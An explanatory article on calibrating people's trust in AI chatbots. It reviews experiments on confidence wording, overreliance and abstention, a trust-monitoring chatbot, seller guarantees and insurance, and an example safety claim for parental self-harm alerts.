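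People were also worse than the models at discrimination, meaning the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models gave the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time, while people rated it higher only about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. A disclaimer that made everyone 20 points less confident about every answer could shrink the calibration error, but it would not change discrimination.

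Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it was correct. A product that pads its answers will therefore tend to gain more trust than its accuracy justifies.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to begin with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their confidence to match. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers analysed only the cases in which the phrase fitted the model's own probability. They simulated this result from existing responses, and no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The models are also several generations old, so the gaps may be a different size in current ones.

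Better-judged trust didn't lead to better answers. When people overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can find a better one. Outside an experiment, they could at least look up the answer or ask an expert.

People also disagree about what a chatbot's stated confidence means. In interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some chatbot users took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

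In an experiment with 5,151 people, labels, percentages and source indicators had small effects on how people saw a chatbot's answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Few real users get that feedback straight away, so the small early effects may be the ones that matter in practice. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

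### Measuring trust while the product runs

A product could watch for signs of overtrust and respond to them instead of giving everyone the same warning. Ding and colleagues built their CRiDiT chatbot to do this. It continually estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and acts when the gap between them passes a threshold.

The user's score depends mostly on behaviour. Whether the user accepts each answer counts for about 85% of it, and the user's own ratings for the rest. The chatbot turns these into a weight of evidence for trust, b, and a weight that remains undecided, u, and calculates

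H = b + au,

where a is the share of the undecided weight that it counts as trust. The machine's score works in the same way, but always counts half of the undecided weight. It starts with 0.85 in favour of the system and 0.15 undecided, so M = 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925. Good and bad events then move the weights, and when the evidence conflicts, the calculation divides the conflicting part between the two sides so that one serious failure doesn't vanish among many successes.

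In one session, a person with no legal background used the chatbot for a legal task, with a threshold of 0.06. After two planted faults, M had fallen to 0.492 while H was 0.876, a gap of 0.384. Once the person had seen the second faulty answer, H fell to 0.650.

That reaction was not typical. The machine's score fell 25 times across the fifteen sessions, and 16 of those times the user's score didn't change. When an overtrusting user saw only the standard warning to verify the output, H stayed the same 21 times out of 26. Corrections were more reliable and narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust, but they did so by improving the answers, which raised M. Explanations that corrected nothing narrowed the gap in one case out of four and raised the user's trust in three. These samples are small, but improving the product seems to be the most reliable way to reduce overtrust.

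The largest obstacle to selling such a system is finding M. In these sessions, a hidden observer planted the faults and decided how serious they were. A commercial product would have to detect its own errors, and if it could do that well, correcting them would be better than warning about them.

The seller would also control the score. Because M started from a general exam result, the chatbot classed all fifteen users as undertrusting before they had asked anything. Its standard message for undertrust includes "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." A company that overrated its own product could therefore use the tool to promote the product instead of calibrating trust.

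### Whether customers like the better designs

Companies have some reason to fear that customers will dislike these methods. In the meal experiment, people performed best on wrong suggestions with the designs they trusted and liked least. This was a correlation, and the average differences in trust and liking between forcing and ordinary designs could be due to chance. But Buçinca and colleagues found a clearer pattern among people who enjoy demanding thought, who also gained most from forcing. They trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.56 versus 3.89 out of 5) and were less inclined to use them often (3.44 versus 3.75). A company that chose its design by customer ratings would therefore reject the one that helped these customers most.

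Ratings were similarly misleading in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. People found the two sets of questions more helpful together than either set alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

Other findings suggest that candour can please people. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues were fairly forgiving of a chatbot that was wrong after admitting low confidence, but less forgiving of one that was confidently wrong. "I would probably not use AI again," one said of a confident mistake. However, the interviewees were imagining these situations, and people often keep using products they have sworn to abandon.

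Customers may also be more likely to accept advice from an AI that sometimes withholds it, at least if they consider themselves expert. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. All the advice was sound. Among people who considered themselves expert, those with the selective adviser accepted 67% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake, compared with 41% for those whose adviser always gave advice. They also found the selective adviser less tiring. People who did not consider themselves expert tended to accept less advice from it, though that difference could be due to chance.

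A company whose product withholds advice when it is unsure could benefit from this effect. But the adviser in the experiment withheld advice at random, so its silences were no guide to its reliability. A company could get the same benefit by having its product withhold advice at random occasionally and marketing it as "selective".

None of these researchers measured sales. Participants in a paid study can't cancel a subscription or choose a competitor, so it remains unknown whether candour wins or loses customers. A company could find out by showing the product's error rate to half of its website visitors and comparing how many in each half buy, and how many are still customers a year later.

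### Promises that cost the seller money

An honest company also has to compete with rivals that can falsely advertise a better number. It can respond with a promise that would cost a dishonest rival more than it costs the honest company. The bookkeeper, for example, loses $1,000 on each wrong payment. Suppose two sellers both advertise an invoice reader as 99.9% reliable and charge $3 per invoice. One is telling the truth, but the other's reader is only 98% reliable. The table shows what various promises would cost each seller, ignoring running costs.

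| Promise | Cost per invoice at 99.9% | Cost per invoice at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| None, just the claim | $0 | $0 |
| Refund the $3 fee for each wrong payment | $0.003 | $0.06 |
| Pay $1,000 for each wrong payment, if customers notice all of them | $1 | $20 |
| Pay $1,000 for each wrong payment, if customers notice one in ten | $0.10 | $2 |
| Refund all fees if an audit of 300 invoices finds three or more errors | $0.01 | $2.82 |

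If customers notice every error, the honest seller can afford the $1,000 guarantee and the other cannot, since it would lose $17 on every invoice. A buyer who sees the guarantee can therefore infer something about the product, which the bare claim would not have allowed. In general, a payment of G per error separates the two sellers when

m/p₂ < G < m/p₁,

where m is what the seller earns per use, p₁ the honest seller's error rate and p₂ the other's. Here any payment between $150 and $3,000 would do, so a guarantee can be credible without covering the customer's whole loss. Refunding the fee for each error is far too small.

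Guarantees fail when customers don't notice errors. If they notice only one in ten, the dishonest seller still keeps $1 per invoice after paying every claim. The audit avoids this by looking for errors instead of waiting for complaints. It would trigger a refund for about 0.4% of the honest seller's customers and 94% of the dishonest seller's. Checking 300 invoices at $5 each costs $1,500, or 15 cents per invoice for a customer who processes 10,000. For missed self-harm alerts, which families may discover only after a tragedy, test conversations could replace the audit.

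A small company with a good product may still be unable to pay for an unlucky run of failures, and a guarantee from a bankrupt firm is worthless. Insurance can help, and it can also inform buyers, because an insurer that must pay for failures has its own reason to test the product. Covering $1,000 per wrong payment would cost an insurer about $1 per invoice for the honest seller and $20 for the other, before its own expenses, so a low premium would be evidence of reliability.

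This works only if the insurer can tell the two products apart. If it charged both sellers the average, $10.50, the honest one would do better to drop the insurance, as in any market for lemons. AI failures are also harder to pool than house fires, because one faulty update can hit every customer on the same day. And a policy that pays the seller's legal bills may protect the company without entitling customers to any compensation.

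A limit on compensation can undo any of these promises, and software contracts often set one at some multiple of the customer's fees. Suppose the bookkeeper processes 1,000 invoices a month and pays $36,000 a year in fees. She can expect wrong payments to cost her $12,000 a year with the honest seller's reader and $240,000 with the dishonest seller's. If the contract limits compensation to a year's fees, the dishonest seller forfeits everything it earns from her. If the limit is one month's fees, both sellers can expect to pay about $3,000, and she can no longer use the guarantee to tell which product is better.

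Buyers should also look for clauses that exclude indirect losses, unusual inputs or mistakes the customer could have caught. The last exclusion matters most when a company sells a product as a way to save time. If the bookkeeper must check every invoice to keep her guarantee, the seller has not promised that she can stop checking.

### What a calibrated safety claim contains

To help people trust a product the right amount, a claim has to give them enough information to decide when to rely on it. The following example, with invented figures, shows how a company might describe a chatbot's parental alerts.

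| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Alerts a parent when a teenager mentions suicide or self-harm |
| Conditions | Typed conversations in English, on accounts linked to a parent's |
| Missed dangers | 36 of 300 test conversations, or 12% (probably between 9% and 16%) |
| False alarms | 20 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, or 2% (probably between 1% and 3%) |
| Tester | An outside laboratory that chose the conversations and published every result |
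| Date and version | October 2026, on the version then on sale |
| Known failures | Often misses slang and indirect hints; does not cover voice conversations |

Both error rates are necessary because a company can improve either one by making the other worse. It could eliminate false alarms with an alert that never goes off, or missed alerts with one that always goes off. The number of tests matters too. An alert that misses nothing in 20 test conversations could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, so it may be no better than one with a 12% miss rate.

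The known failures may be the most useful line, because parents can act on them. A parent who knows that the alerts miss slang can learn the slang, and one who knows that they don't cover voice conversations can ask about those. Parents can use the date and version to check whether the figures still describe the product their child is using.

Few parents will read a table like this, and a longer one might only make the product look more trustworthy, as longer explanations did for the chatbots' answers. The advertisement itself should plainly state the fact most likely to change what people do, such as "Misses about one crisis in eight, so keep asking." The rest can be one click away. The company could back the figures by promising to refund every subscriber if an outside tester repeats the test and finds the alerts miss more than one crisis in five.
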